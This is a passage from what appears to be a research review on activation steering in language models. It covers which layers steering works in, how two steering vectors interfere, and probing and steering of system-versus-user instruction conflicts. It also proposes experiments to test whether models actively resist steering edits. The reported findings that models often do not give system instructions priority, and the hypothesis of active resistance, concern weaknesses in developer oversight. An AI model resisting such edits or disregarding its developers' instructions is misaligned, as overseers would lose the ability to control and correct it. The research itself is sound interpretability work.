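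Whether steering works also depends on the layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied a model's final output step to the activations in its intermediate layers and checked how often this already gave the right next word. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, the best accuracy in any layer closely predicted how well steering could work (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). For factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B, steering worked in late layers but had no effect in the middle layers, even though a more flexible probe could read the answer there.

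In the largest of these studies, *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered free-text responses from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. They counted a response as successful if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Between 11% and 23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates understate what a well-chosen strength can do, because they include many strengths that were too weak or too strong.

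Fan and colleagues could often predict the outcome of steering from activations at the first few tokens, with most of the useful information coming from the first two. Steering that fails therefore usually seems to fail from the start. In the recoveries that McKenzie and colleagues counted, by contrast, steering succeeds at first and then stops controlling the text.

### Two vectors at once

Experimenters can create a fully controlled conflict by adding two steering vectors to a model. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or the use of rhetorical questions, and applied up to four at a time to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They combined the vectors in four ways, including averaging them and applying each in a different layer. Every method weakened the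 traits by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated the others. Stronger steering restored the traits but made the text less coherent.

One trait can dominate another because of the lengths of their vectors and the angle between them, rather than because the model gives it priority. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the tone vectors for "concise" and "expert", which partly oppose each other, and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic", which partly overlap. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of −0.45, adding both moves the activations by only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each. With a cosine of 0.46, it moves them by 1.46 along each, which may be too much.

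Unequal lengths make this worse. If the "expert" vector has length 3 and the "concise" vector has length 1, their sum moves the activations by 3 − 0.45 = 2.55 in the expert direction and by 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35 in the concise direction. The model would become less concise than it was without steering, even though the experimenter added the "concise" vector. Swapping the lengths would reverse the result, so this dominance would not show how the model ranks the two traits.

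Applying the vectors in separate layers avoids adding them directly. In a review of earlier work, *SYNC* (2026) reports that this worked better than merging them in one layer because the behaviours interfered with each other less. Subbiah and colleagues still found losses with that method, so the geometry of the sum does not fully explain them. Later layers have to process both edits, and some combinations of traits may be hard for the model to write anyway.

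### System instructions against user instructions

Developers intend the system prompt, which they write, to override conflicting instructions from the user. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that models often don't follow this ranking, which raises the question of whether they represent it internally.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose. Each model followed such instructions more than 94% of the time on average when there was no conflicting instruction. When the two conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system instruction ranged across models from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96%.

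To isolate the effect of the system role, the team also put both instructions in the user's message. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it came from the system than when it came first in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the instruction 29 points less often when it came from the system. Two models showed almost no difference, so not all language models follow the intended ranking.

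A probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations predicted which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow, with 97% accuracy, before it began to write. A classifier that used only which instructions were in conflict and how the prompt phrased them reached 80%, so the activations carried additional information. Probes for two other models reached 95% and 93%. But probes trained on one category of instruction and tested on another averaged only 50% and 56% in these two models, where guessing gives 50%. This is evidence against a single internal signal for "follow the system".

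The team then steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share of coherent responses that followed the system from 13.2% to only 15.6%. The average of four probe directions, one for each conflict, raised that share to 53.0%, a shift of about 2 in log odds. With this averaged direction, the model followed the system in more than 65% of coherent responses in six of the eight combinations of conflict and role, but almost never in the other two.

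Counting only coherent responses was important because, with another steering direction, 27.6% of all outputs appeared to follow the system instruction, but 98.3% of all outputs were repetition loops. Some coherent responses were also wrongly counted as successes. In one case, the system instruction specified the present tense and the user asked for the past. The steered model wrote in the future tense, which the automatic check accepted as present.

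*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), an earlier study of the same model, compared the system role with social pressure. In some prompts, the system and the user gave conflicting instructions. In others, the user's message attributed one instruction to a majority and a conflicting one to a minority. The probe directions for the two kinds of conflict were almost unrelated. Zeng then measured how much the words of each instruction directly raised or lowered the score of the answer's first word. One instruction raised the score and the other lowered it in 26% of system-user conflicts and 16% of majority-minority conflicts. In these cases, the instruction that raised the score was the system's in 11% of the system-user conflicts and the majority's in 72% of the majority-minority conflicts.

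Zeng also tried to transfer the majority's influence to the system role by adding the difference between the two kinds of prompt. In a few case studies, this seemed to make the model follow instructions more closely, whichever role they came from. A random vector had a partly similar effect, so the evidence is weak.

These studies found that system instructions did not consistently take priority over user instructions, either across models or across kinds of instruction. The studies also mostly read and edited a representation of the conflict's outcome, much like the next-action representations in Sokoban, rather than a separate representation of each instruction.

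### Telling three explanations apart

Suppose steering adds 3 to the score for going off topic, and the model stays on topic because something else contributes −4. The −4 could come from a fixed tendency. It could come from the prompt, which the model rereads at every token. Or it could come from active resistance, an opposing contribution that grows because of the steering. The total is −1 in all three cases, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the model's behaviour at one steering strength.

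Two measurements could settle this question. The first compares the opposing contribution with and without steering on identical text. The second blocks the model's attention to the prompt, and to any earlier text that repeats the task, during steering.

| Explanation | Opposition without steering | Opposition with steering | With steering and the prompt blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cancellation | −4 | −4 | −4 |
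| Continuing pressure from the prompt | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Active resistance | −1 | −4 | Depends on whether the resistance uses the prompt |

Activations with and without steering should be compared on the same text, because steering changes what the model writes, and the new text also changes the activations. Fan and colleagues use such a comparison to predict whether steering will succeed. They run the first tokens of a steered response through the unsteered model and compare the activations in several layers. To look for resistance, an experimenter could repeat this at several steering strengths and measure whether later layers increasingly counteract the steering vector.

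Increased opposition to steering would not be enough by itself to show that a model resists it, because language models rescale their activations between layers, which can shrink the effect of any large edit. The opposition would have to be stronger than it is for random vectors of the same length. Removing the components that produce the opposition should also make steering more effective with the text held fixed.

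Blocking the prompt would also help to interpret other failed edits, such as the single-layer copying in the grid-world agent.

McKenzie and colleagues came closest to testing active resistance when they removed the 26 features, but the model then wrote different text, so the features may have been responding to the words instead of the steering. Removing the features on a fixed passage, just after the model has started over, would avoid this problem. If the removal raised the odds of an off-topic next word with steering on but left them unchanged with steering off, that would be good evidence that the features counteract the vector.
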